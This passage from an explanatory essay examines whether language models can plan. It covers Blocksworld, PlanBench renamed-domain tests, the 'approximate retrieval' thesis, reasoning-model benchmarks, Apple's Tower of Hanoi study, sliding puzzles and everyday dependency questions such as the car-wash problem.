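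Block's point is sound for imaginary machines, but a real model has to fit its table into its weights. A program by BartMassey (2024), *Compute the number of states for an n-block Blocks World planning problem*, counts the possible arrangements by dividing the blocks into stacks and ordering each stack. Three blocks can form one stack in 6 ways, a stack of two beside a single block in 6, and three single blocks in 1, for a total of 13. Five blocks have 501 arrangements and ten have 58,941,091. A table covering every pair of start and complete goal would need 251,001 entries for five blocks and about 3.5 quadrillion for ten.

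A more compact table could use a single entry for all problems that differ only in which block has which letter. It would still need more than 950 million entries for ten blocks and more than 10²² for twenty. A very large model might conceivably hold the ten-block table, though nobody has written out all those plans for it to learn from. No model could hold the twenty-block table, so a model that reliably solves randomly generated twenty-block problems isn't looking up the answers.

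A planner may still be following the all-to-the-table recipe, which is to move every block to the table and then build the goal stacks. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018) states this recipe in a single sentence. The recipe gets no longer as the problems grow, so a planner could recall it even when there are too many arrangements to memorize. Limiting the space on the table can reveal whether a planner is using the recipe, because one that follows it will run out of room.

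### What competence reveals about a world model

A world model is an internal representation of states and of how actions change them, which the system uses. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently competent agent must at least have the information for one. Their theorem assumes:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
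- The probabilities of an action's results depend only on the present state and the action, and don't change over time.
- The agent sees the whole state and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- For every goal made up of at most *n* successive subgoals, or of alternatives between such sequences, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

Let *P* be the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. Anyone who can set the agent goals and observe its choices can then estimate *P* with an error of at most

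√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method amounts to offering the agent bets. Suppose the hand succeeds in stacking B on C in 80% of attempts. The agent will make ten attempts, and its first move commits it to one of two goals: at most *k* successes, or more than *k*. The better bet is "more than 7" when *k* is 7, with a 68% chance, and "at most 8" when *k* is 8, with a 62% chance. If the agent switches goals between these two values, its choices fit a success rate of about 0.8. Longer sequences allow more precise estimates. For *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most 0.06.

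Richens and colleagues tried this on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. They also prove that an agent whose goals cover only the immediate result of its next action needs no such model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and agents that choose partly at random. The second extension matters for language models because they usually pick tokens with some randomness.

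But the theorem doesn't separate inference from recall. A complete version of Block's table would make all the right bets, so an observer could recover the probabilities from it, although the table never calculates with them. Richens and colleagues say they prove that an agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" so broadly that even a rule for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing one. A language model's prompt also often includes the rules, so the model's choices may reflect what it has just read rather than anything it learned in training.

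Showing that a planner uses its world model requires an intervention. An experimenter could change the activations that represent C as on A so that they represent C as on the table, without changing the prompt. If the model then began its plan with "pick up B", the representation would be influencing the model's choice of step.

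## Why did researchers conclude that language models cannot plan?

OpenAI let outside researchers send prompts to GPT-3 and GPT-4 but kept the models' inner workings private, so researchers couldn't edit the activations. Early tests therefore relied on the plans that the models wrote. The best-known tests came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which started with GPT-3 in 2022. Other researchers were already reporting that language models could plan, based mostly on everyday tasks such as kitchen chores. Kambhampati's group objected that people who read such plans tend to forgive steps that nobody could carry out.

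### Testing plans with PlanBench

In PlanBench, the group's own set of tests, each prompt gives the full rules of a domain, usually one solved example, and a new problem to solve. Software converts the model's answer into PDDL and VAL checks it, so no person has to judge the plan. Valmeekam and colleagues generated 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, whose shortest plans have 2 to 16 steps. They also generated Logistics problems, in which trucks and planes deliver packages.

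Only two of PlanBench's eight tasks ask for a plan from scratch. The others test related skills, such as replanning after a block has unexpectedly moved. GPT-4 found a working plan for 34.3% of the Blocksworld problems. It correctly predicted the result of a given series of actions only 31.8% of the time, which is a bad sign for means-end inference, since a planner needs to know what its actions do. Another task repeated the example problem with its goal facts in a different order. GPT-4 could have passed by copying the example's plan, but it passed only 76.8% of the time.

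For comparison, the group gave 50 volunteers one Blocksworld problem each, along with the same rules and a solved example, and recommended using pen and paper. Thirty-nine (78%) wrote a valid plan, and the other eleven all included a step that the rules forbid. GPT-4 usually had to list its actions straight away, but it still solved only 35.6% of problems when prompted to write out the state before and after each action.

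### What happened when the names changed

PlanBench also includes renamed problems. In one version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb" and "stack" becomes "overcome". The plan for the three-block tower then begins "feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C". Another version uses random strings such as "wio5amhq7814n006". Drew McDermott introduced renamed domains to the International Planning Competition in 1998, to check that the competing programs didn't depend on knowing a particular domain.

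The table shows how many of the 600 problems each model solved with one example in the prompt. The first four rows come from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), and the last two from *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024).

| Model | Plain names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
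| GPT-3 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| InstructGPT | 41 | 14 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 19 | no result |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 284 | 21 | no result |

Without an example, GPT-4 solved 210 plain problems, one with misleading names and none with random strings. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 376 plain problems without an example, the most of any ordinary language model in the 2024 tests, but only five with misleading names.

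The prompt still stated every rule, so the researchers took the drop in performance as a sign that the models had solved the plain problems by retrieval, recognising familiar patterns.

Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a complete key and suggested that it translate the problems back into Blocksworld, but it still solved only 10%. This result is hard to explain with any simple account of GPT-4's failures, because the key should have helped whether GPT-4 was retrieving remembered plans or reasoning about the problem.

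Valmeekam and colleagues also retested InstructGPT on problems it had solved, using a different example in the prompt, and its accuracy fell sharply. They concluded that it was matching patterns and had not formed a model of the domain. But InstructGPT had solved only 41 problems, some of them probably by luck, and lucky successes often disappear when the prompt changes.

A more telling result came when the researchers rechecked GPT-4's failed plans under much looser rules, which let the hand take any action at any time and ignored anything an action would make false. Under these rules, a plan for the three-block tower succeeds if it includes "stack A on B" and "stack B on C" anywhere, in either order. About 39% of GPT-4's Blocksworld plans still failed, which means they typically lacked a step that would have made part of the goal true. A planner working backwards from the goal looks for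 such a step first.

### The case for approximate retrieval

Kambhampati explains these results by calling language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words, traditionally by counting which words followed them in a body of text. According to slides for a talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, a language model can't store such counts because the table would be too large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context of 3,000, it would need about 50,000³⁰⁰⁰ entries, far more than the 176 billion weights of a large model. Training has to compress the table, which groups similar sequences together.

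The model therefore reconstructs a plausible continuation one word at a time, rather than looking up a stored plan as a database would, and the result may combine parts of many plans. Kambhampati calls this "approximate retrieval". It can produce plans that nobody has written before, so a new plan is not enough to refute him. It also explains why some plans sound right but don't work, since nothing in the process checks that the parts fit together.

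He adds that a planner has to know which actions exist and what they do, and also has to assemble them into a sequence in which no step interferes with another. Language models are trained on enough text to be good at the first task. In his view, many reports that models can plan tested little else, because a wedding plan that nobody tries to follow can look fine even if its steps conflict. Assembling a plan often requires search, and Kambhampati sees nothing in the training or use of language models that would provide it. His group also points out that an ordinary language model's computing time depends on the length of its answer, not the difficulty of the problem. This is a serious limitation for hard problems, but it doesn't explain failures on problems with only three blocks. It also matters less once a model can write out its working before it answers.

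Developers can also fine-tune a model by training it further on planning problems and their solutions. Kambhampati accepts that this may improve the model's guesses, but argues that it only turns planning into retrieval from memory, much as practice turns a person's careful reasoning into habit. After his group fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems, it solved only 122 of the 600 test problems, up from 6 without that training.

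Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, tested the argument about fine-tuning better. They trained a model with seven billion weights on 4,000 problems in each of eight domains, with plans of 3 to 16 steps. It solved 98.5% of new Blocksworld problems of similar length, but only 13.5% of those that needed 17 to 32 steps. It solved no problems in two unfamiliar domains and none with renamed actions. On the renamed problems, it often wrote irrelevant actions from the domains it had trained on, as one would expect of a model that retrieves.

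Another version of the model had learned to write out each action's preconditions and effects as it planned. In the unfamiliar domains, every plan it wrote was executable, meaning each action was allowed when its turn came, but none reached the goal. So the model could apply the rules of a domain it had never seen, but it couldn't choose actions that would reach the goal. Training the basic fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning raised its score in the unfamiliar domains from zero to 12.5%, though its score on renamed problems stayed at zero. Kambhampati was right that fine-tuning on solved problems can produce a narrow skill, but it doesn't follow that every kind of training must.

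### Could anything refute the thesis?

If language models only retrieve, their success should depend on how closely a problem resembles their training text. They should do worse when the names change, gains from fine-tuning should not carry over to new domains, and how hard a problem is for a planner should matter little. The evidence on difficulty is mixed. GPT-4 was not consistently better on problems with shorter solutions. But in early tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, GPT-3 and InstructGPT solved no problem with five blocks, and none of their correct plans had more than eight steps.

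But "similar" has no fixed limit. A model might group problems by whether a block that has to move is covered, and respond by uncovering it. It would then be using the same facts as a planner, whatever the blocks are called. If that also counts as approximate retrieval, no plan could refute the thesis. Kambhampati also sets a high standard for reasoning, by which someone who finds a shortcut is reasoning only if they can establish from first principles that it works. Grade 1, the minimum for means-end inference, doesn't require that.

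His group nevertheless treated improvement on renamed problems as evidence against retrieval. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), the group's best-known statement of its position, recommends using language models to suggest plans and a sound verifier to check them. The group described OpenAI's first reasoning model, released later that year, quite differently.

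### The first reasoning model

OpenAI released two versions of this model in September 2024, o1-preview and the cheaper o1-mini. The scores below come from *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024). Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes to marked squares and can get a box permanently stuck.

| Problems | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 97.8% | 56.6% |
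| The same with misleading names | 52.8% | 19.1% |
| The same with random strings | 37.3% | 3.5% |
| Logistics | 94% | no result |
| Logistics with random strings | 52% | no result |
| Blocksworld, 6–20 blocks | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 10.9% |

With the standard prompts, no earlier model had solved even 5% of the problems with misleading names. The researchers made up the random strings for this test, so o1-preview couldn't have seen them in training. They wrote that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner", whereas earlier models were, roughly speaking, approximate retrievers. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning traces, so the researchers could only guess at the cause. They suspected that reinforcement learning had taught it to produce useful chains of thought.

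The researchers also gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals. It said that 27 had no solution, returned an empty plan for 19, and wrote a full plan for the other 54. Recognising that these goals were impossible didn't require an exhaustive search. In ordinary Blocksworld, the hand can turn any arrangement into any other, so an impossible goal must contradict itself, such as by requiring C on D and D on C. A planner that examined the goal carefully would notice this before considering any moves. However, the prompt told the model to find a plan and answer only with a sequence of actions, which may have discouraged it from saying that there was none. When random strings replaced ordinary words in the problems, o1-preview recognised only 16% of impossible problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of solvable ones impossible.

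Some of the model's justifications were odd. In one answer, it counted a goal as achieved because the required fact had been true at some point during the plan. In another, it concluded that A was on C because A was on B and B was on C.

The researchers also stressed that o1-preview was expensive and slow. A hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4, and the group's experiments with o1 cost more than $4,000. On plain Blocksworld, o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds per problem, while Fast Downward, a classical planner, took 0.12 seconds and solved every problem. We can't tell from the cost whether a model infers, but the extra spending could help explain the improvement. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) reports a case study in which other ways of spending the same money on extra computation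 did just as well.

### No inference, or unreliable inference?

The drop on renamed problems shows that the models depended on wording, but not that they never inferred anything. A weak reasoner can depend on wording too, and the group's human volunteers didn't try the renamed problems.

PlanBench's scoring also makes a decline in reasoning look like a collapse, since a single wrong step usually ruins the plan. Suppose GPT-4 reasoned imperfectly, with the same independent chance of getting each step of an eight-step plan right. If that chance were 87.5%, GPT-4 would complete 34% of its plans, which matches its score on problems with ordinary names. If misleading names cut the chance to 67.5%, it would complete 4.3%, which matches its score on those problems. In this example, the misleading names make GPT-4's reasoning less reliable but don't eliminate it.

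That defence is much less convincing for the tests without an example, in which GPT-4 solved one problem in 600 when the names were misleading. On the same assumptions, its chance of getting each step right would be about 45%. Small Blocksworld problems offer only a few legal moves at a time, so this is not much better than picking one at random. This low accuracy, together with the plans that left out part of the goal, makes retrieval the better explanation for most of what GPT-4 and its predecessors did. The conclusion that language models cannot plan is still too strong, because it rested largely on the argument that next-word prediction provides no way to search, and the tests covered particular models and prompts.

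Unreliable inference is the more natural explanation for o1-preview's failures. But its failures on large problems don't fit a constant error rate per step. At such a rate, a model that completed 97.8% of eight-step plans would complete about 92% of thirty-step plans, yet o1-preview solved only 23.6% of the problems that needed 20 steps or more. It may have found it harder to keep track of more blocks, or its method may have worked only for small problems. The researchers also suspected that OpenAI had limited its reasoning tokens per problem.

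One of o1-preview's failed plans, which Valmeekam and colleagues print in full, was nearly correct. The task was to build a new tower from six blocks, with B on C. At the fourth step, o1-preview stacked B on C while E was still on top of C, which the rules forbid. It then stacked D on B. If we change the fourth step to "put down B" and delete the next two, the result is a valid 20-step plan. The model had worked out, or at least written down, how to build the whole tower, but it tried to achieve one part of the goal too early.

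## How well do reasoning models plan now?

The largest Blocksworld problems that o1-preview attempted had 20 blocks. Corrêa and colleagues set problems with up to 477 blocks, and the longest plan from one of the classical planners they ran for comparison had 1,194 steps. They took eight domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems in each, so that no model would have seen the answers in training.

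Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each problem and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each system solved, first with ordinary names and then with random strings in their place.

| System | Plain names | Random strings |
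|---|---|---|
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a track of the 2023 competition. GPT-3.5 solved no problems in this test, and GPT-4.1 solved 20 plain problems but no renamed ones.

It is important to test models on new problems because older ones have been public for years, and models may have seen their solutions in training. Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, found that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking each solved 63.4% of 93 problems from competitions held between 2000 and 2014. They could not tell how much of this success came from solutions the models had seen in training.

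Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu comes mostly from two domains. In Childsnack, where the task is to make and serve sandwiches to children with allergies, Gemini solved 44 problems to the planner's 23. In Spanner, it solved all 45 to the planner's 30. Scorpion Maidu solved more problems across the other six domains, 181 to 156. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner, a worker walks one way along a path towards some loose nuts, and each spanner breaks after tightening one nut. Picking up every spanner on the way always works. Sokoban has no such rule, and Gemini solved 15 problems there to the planner's 22.

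The models also need far more computing power. The planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically took seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 GiB of GPU memory.

### Did Gemini recognise the renamed problems?

A new problem can come from a domain that is decades old. Replacing names with random strings should have hidden the domain, but Gemini 3.1 Pro often named it in its reasoning trace. For instance, it might notice that something was pushing objects around a grid and conclude that the domain was Sokoban. It consistently recognised four of the eight domains and never recognised the others. If familiarity with the domain explained its scores, renaming should have lowered them most in the four domains it didn't recognise.

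| Domain | Recognised when renamed? | Plain names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | yes | 34 | 31 | −3 |
| Floortile | yes | 25 | 18 | −7 |
| Sokoban | yes | 15 | 14 | −1 |
| Transport | yes | 30 | 34 | +4 |
| Childsnack | no | 44 | 40 | −4 |
| Miconic | no | 36 | 35 | −1 |
| Rovers | no | 16 | 15 | −1 |
| Spanner | no | 45 | 44 | −1 |

The number of problems Gemini solved fell from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others, a net loss of seven in each group. Its largest loss came in Floortile, where robots paint a pattern on a floor, and Gemini named that domain in its traces. Robots can't stand on painted tiles, so one early mistake can cut off the rest of the floor. Knowing the domain didn't prevent such mistakes, though random strings may have made them more likely.

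These are small numbers from single attempts. Without the names, Gemini did better on Transport and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, solved four more Blocksworld problems, so a difference of three or four problems may be luck. The comparison makes a large benefit from recognition unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. A model may also use what it knows about a domain without naming it. For example, Miconic, in which an elevator carries passengers between floors, is close to a delivery problem with one vehicle.

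Some of the loss may come from token limits rather than recall, since Gemini wrote much longer traces on the renamed problems and sometimes ran out of tokens. Recall is harder to rule out for DeepSeek-R1, which solved 19 Blocksworld problems with plain names but only three when the names were random strings.

### Clearing every block, or only those in the way

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu in Blocksworld, probably in part because it routinely moved every block to the table first, even when part of a tower was already correct. This method requires no search and takes at most four actions per block.

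The model still had to work out from a list of facts which block was on which, and track the blocks' positions for hundreds of steps. But the recipe's first moves don't depend on the goal, so they aren't evidence of means-end inference. Even so, any valid plan earned full marks, so a planner that reasoned well about means might have picked the same safe method.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro problems in which the method matters, because the goal mentions only a few of the blocks. One has 50 blocks in six towers, and the goal is simply to have block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks lie on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16. If *D* is the number of blocks lying on top of the *k* blocks in the goal, the shortest plan in most of these problems has

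2*D* + 2(*k* − 1)

actions, which here is 22. Putting every block on the table first would take 90. Gemini found a 22-action plan. It also found a shortest plan for each of the next 14 problems in the series, the last of which needs 422 actions.

So Gemini 3 Pro left alone the blocks that didn't matter to the goal, which a planner following the all-to-the-table recipe would not do. It did nearly as well when Bohnet and colleagues disguised the same problems as operations on a graph, with no mention of blocks, hands or tables. In that series, it found shortest plans for 14 of the 33 problems in disguise and 16 of the 33 in their original form.

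The study's abstract overstates the result when it describes the model as tracking the optimum with near-perfect precision. The appendix reports valid plans for only 61 of 174 Blocksworld problems across four series. The series grew until the model failed, so the exact proportion means little, but it is far from near-perfect. LAMA solved 24, though it had 60 seconds per problem rather than the 30 minutes that Corrêa and colleagues allowed.

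Finding a shortest plan was also easier than it sounds, because in three of the four series it is enough to remove whatever lies on the goal blocks and then build from the bottom up. In the fourth, each tower held two goal blocks, and this routine wasted moves. Gemini solved 18 of those 50 problems, five of them with a shortest plan, and most of its other valid plans were 20 to 35% too long. Bohnet and colleagues think it fell back on a less efficient strategy when its usual one no longer suited the problem.

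They also found that Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was. They take this as evidence that it simulated the moves one by one, though they concede they can't rule out that it was repeating a pattern. I would expect the same linear growth from a trace that merely wrote out the plan a few times, since a single action takes roughly ten tokens.

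### Do long answers test planning or execution?

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known case against reasoning models, tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude almost always solved the puzzle with five discs, which takes 31 moves. The models began to fail at seven or eight discs, and with a few more they never solved it. Near that point they also started writing shorter reasoning traces, although they had plenty of tokens left.

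*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, attributed the models' failures to the design of Apple's experiment. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the models lost marks for failing to solve them. Models also sometimes cut a long list of moves short and noted this in their output. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, several models supplied one in under 5,000 tokens.

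The point about unsolvable puzzles was correct, and the Apple researchers dropped those cases. The program is weaker evidence, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise in recursion and a model could remember the code. Length limits also don't explain the early mistakes. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that the first wrong move in the eight-disc puzzle, which takes 255 moves, typically came around move 40.

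A better reply separates planning (deciding on the steps) from execution (carrying them out). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested execution alone, using a task that required no planning. They gave models a list that paired common words with numbers, then named one word after another and asked for the running total. Without written reasoning, the best model in their main comparison, Qwen3-32B, got almost every first step right, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. Models also made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones in the preceding text. Reasoning models didn't have this second problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in one answer.

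With a constant accuracy *p* per step and no corrections, a model's chance of finishing falls to one half after about

ln 0.5 / ln *p*

steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. To finish the eight-disc puzzle half the time, a model would need to get 99.7% of its moves right.

One of Apple's results supports this reply. When the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same size as before, so finding the method can't have been the main obstacle. The researchers concluded instead that the models are bad at following logical steps. Both sides can be right. Long plans require reliable execution, because a planner that loses track of the discs can't tell which moves are possible, but a mistake at move 40 is poor evidence about why the model chose the first 39 moves.

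Claude's failure on the river-crossing puzzle is harder to explain away. Three actors and their three agents must cross in a boat that holds two, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The solution takes only 11 crossings, yet Claude usually went wrong after about four. Small slips don't build up that fast in a model that can make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. The Apple researchers suspect that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, which would support the view that Claude relies on retrieving solutions.

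*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) is at the other extreme, a test that needs almost no planning. Each puzzle is a straight corridor with one box, which the player must push to the far end by repeating the same move the right number of times. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B got steadily worse once the solution took more than about 25 moves. Monti and colleagues attribute this mainly to miscounting the squares. Giving GPT-5-mini a classical planner helped only modestly, because the model often described a corridor of the wrong length. The PDDL version of Sokoban gives every square its own name, so a model doesn't have to count a row of identical symbols.

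### Sliding puzzles, eleven months apart

Sliding-tile puzzles require more choice. In the 8-puzzle, eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three grid with one gap, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. The player often has to move a tile out of its correct place to let another through.

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models, without tools, on 50 random boards. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% with its most helpful prompt. That rose to 68% when it was given three more attempts from the point of failure and told what its error was and how long the shortest solution was. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only one board on its first attempts. The models often failed by making illegal moves, which suggests that they lost track of the tiles.

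The researchers then removed that difficulty by updating the board themselves, listing the legal moves and asking for one move at a time. No model solved any of the puzzles, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run. The set-up was harsh because each request showed only the current board and the previous move. A model couldn't carry a planned route over to the next request, and following a different route each time can lead back to earlier positions. Still, a planner that found a shortest route from every position would have solved the puzzles, so the result points to weak search.

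*Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (Cheng and Ling, October 2026) reports results for newer models, including OpenAI's Astra, from the GPT-6 generation, on a four-by-four grid. Up to three of the central cells were blocked. The models had no tools and had to write the whole solution at once. The first two columns of figures cover boards that need 10 to 40 moves, and the last covers boards that need 50 or 60.

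| Model | Solved | Solved in the fewest moves | Solved, longer boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 11.7% |

These boards are easier than random ones in one respect, because Cheng and Ling chose them so that a shortest solution never moves a tile further from its place. Any plan that avoids such moves is a shortest plan, but 73% of Astra's plans were longer. In those plans, Astra must have moved some tile away from its place and later brought it back. On the longer boards, it used an average of 71 more moves than necessary, so it can reach the goal reliably without finding an efficient route.

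In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls Apple's findings wrong, attributes them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The article gives no test results to support this. Sliding tiles weren't among Apple's puzzles, but Astra's perfect record fits his claim. The two GPT-5.6 models fit it less well, since both solved fewer of the longer boards, and Luna solved hardly any. About 80% of Luna's answers on those boards used only legal moves but didn't reach the goal, so illegal moves explain few of its failures.

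Kambhampati gave Quanta Magazine another explanation for the progress. He thinks newer models have absorbed more examples of what reasoning steps look like and can imitate longer runs of them, mostly without learning the underlying algorithm. Success on longer puzzles of a familiar kind won't show whether he is right, because better execution would also produce it. An unfamiliar puzzle with a short solution would be more informative, because the model would have less to imitate and few steps in which errors could accumulate.

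### What these scores rule out

Models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro can plan, if planning means producing valid plans for new problems. They can't be looking up stored answers to problems with hundreds of blocks, and Gemini's scores on renamed problems show that it doesn't depend heavily on familiar words. A process that did nothing to make the parts of a plan fit together would hardly ever produce 200 legal steps in a row. So the model must keep track of what its actions change, in its activations or its trace. Grade 1, the minimum for means-end inference, requires this tracking among other things.

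Reasoning from ends to means also requires that the steps come from the goal, and the scores are weaker evidence of this. The longest valid plan that Corrêa and colleagues report is GPT-5's 1,729-step plan for Miconic, an elevator domain. LAMA's longest plan in that domain had 1,438 steps. Fetching and delivering passengers one at a time takes up to four actions each, or up to 1,880 for the 470 passengers in the largest problems, so GPT-5 may well have done something similar. It could have remembered this routine from other delivery problems, or worked it out from the preconditions and effects in the PDDL file. If it worked the routine out, it would have reasoned from ends to means once and then repeated the routine for every passenger.

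## Does planning depend on familiar subject matter?

Some of the earliest evidence that language models could plan came from household chores. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 one chore broken into steps, then asked it for the steps of another, such as getting a glass of milk. Ten people judged whether the steps would complete each of 88 tasks, and on average they accepted 78% of GPT-3's plans. They accepted 70% of the plans written by people, though those writers had to use a program that limited what they could express.

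The researchers also tested the plans in a simulated home, which could carry out only 7.8% of GPT-3's. Some failed because they left out a necessary step, such as opening the fridge before taking the milk. Others used words the simulator didn't recognise, such as "microwave" as a verb. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a more relevant example and replaced each step with the most similar one the simulator allowed, 73% of its plans ran. Wording had therefore caused many of the original failures, though the judges accepted only 66% of the revised plans.

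GPT-3 seemed able to plan kitchen tasks, but it solved only six of PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems, which involved three to five blocks. Household plans are also judged more leniently. Asked how to go to sleep, the smaller GPT-2 wrote the single step "Go to bed", and judges sometimes accepted such plans because they overlooked the missing steps too. A verifier for formal problems stops at the first illegal action. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) found that, on average, only the first 2.65 actions of a language model's plan could be carried out on such problems, while a classical planner's plans averaged 8.4 actions.

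### A recipe with one constraint changed

Strawberry shortcakes show why everyday plans are easy to recall and hard to mark. This is a shortened recipe.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. Make the dough by hand | ingredients |
| 2. Bake it | dough |
| 3. Let the shortcakes cool | baked shortcakes |
| 4. Whip the cream | electric mixer |
| 5. Split and fill the shortcakes | cool shortcakes; whipped cream |

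The web has many recipes like this, so a model can copy both the steps and their order. The cook can also whip the cream at any point before the filling step, so four of the 120 possible orders are correct. Someone marking the plan therefore can't compare it with a single right answer and has to think about what each step needs.

Now suppose the cook borrowed the mixer and has to return it before the shortcakes go into the oven. The printed order no longer works, because it leaves the cream until the shortcakes are cooling. A planner working back from the filled shortcakes would find that they need whipped cream, and that the cream has to be whipped before the mixer goes back. It would move step 4 ahead of step 2. A model that recited the recipe would leave step 4 where it was, and a hurried reader might miss the mistake because the recipe still looks right. As with a changed rule in Blocksworld,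 though, a model could also get the right order by recalling the whole recipe and then moving one step.

### Do models know why one step comes first?

*CaT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tested this knowledge directly by asking models whether one step in a recipe had to come before or after another. It used 57 recipes and 2,840 questions, and the order mattered in half of the questions. It scored models with F1, which penalises both missed and imagined dependencies. Random answers would score about 0.5. The best model that gave only an answer scored 0.60. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 0.73 when it also explained its answers, and o1-preview reached 0.80.

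GPT-4o, answering without an explanation, recognised 92% of the real dependencies but also reported one for 81% of the pairs that had none. That is what one would expect from a model that knew later steps in a recipe usually build on earlier ones, but not what each step was for. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always assumed later steps depend on earlier ones would have given the same answer when the researchers swapped two independent steps and repeated the question. GPT-4o did so only 48% of the time.

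Lal and colleagues also examined 50 of GPT-4o's wrong answers and their explanations. In 40% of them, the model had missed a dependency that ran through an intermediate step. For example, it answered that cooling the shortcakes didn't depend on mixing the flour, although mixing the flour is a step in making them. Backward chaining requires following such links, so these errors are stronger evidence against means-end inference than a mistake about an ingredient such as cream would be.

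### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? Most chatbots recommended walking. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) gives the answer by backward chaining. The car has to be at the car wash to be washed, and it is with its owner, so the owner has to drive it there.

A model that answers "drive" hasn't necessarily reasoned this way, because it may just favour driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. If the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, for instance, they can walk. This resembles the contingency test for rats, because the edit makes an action unnecessary. The table shows how often some of the ten models, and the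 people who checked the questions, chose the more demanding action.

| | When the goal required it | When it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| People | 96% | 10% |

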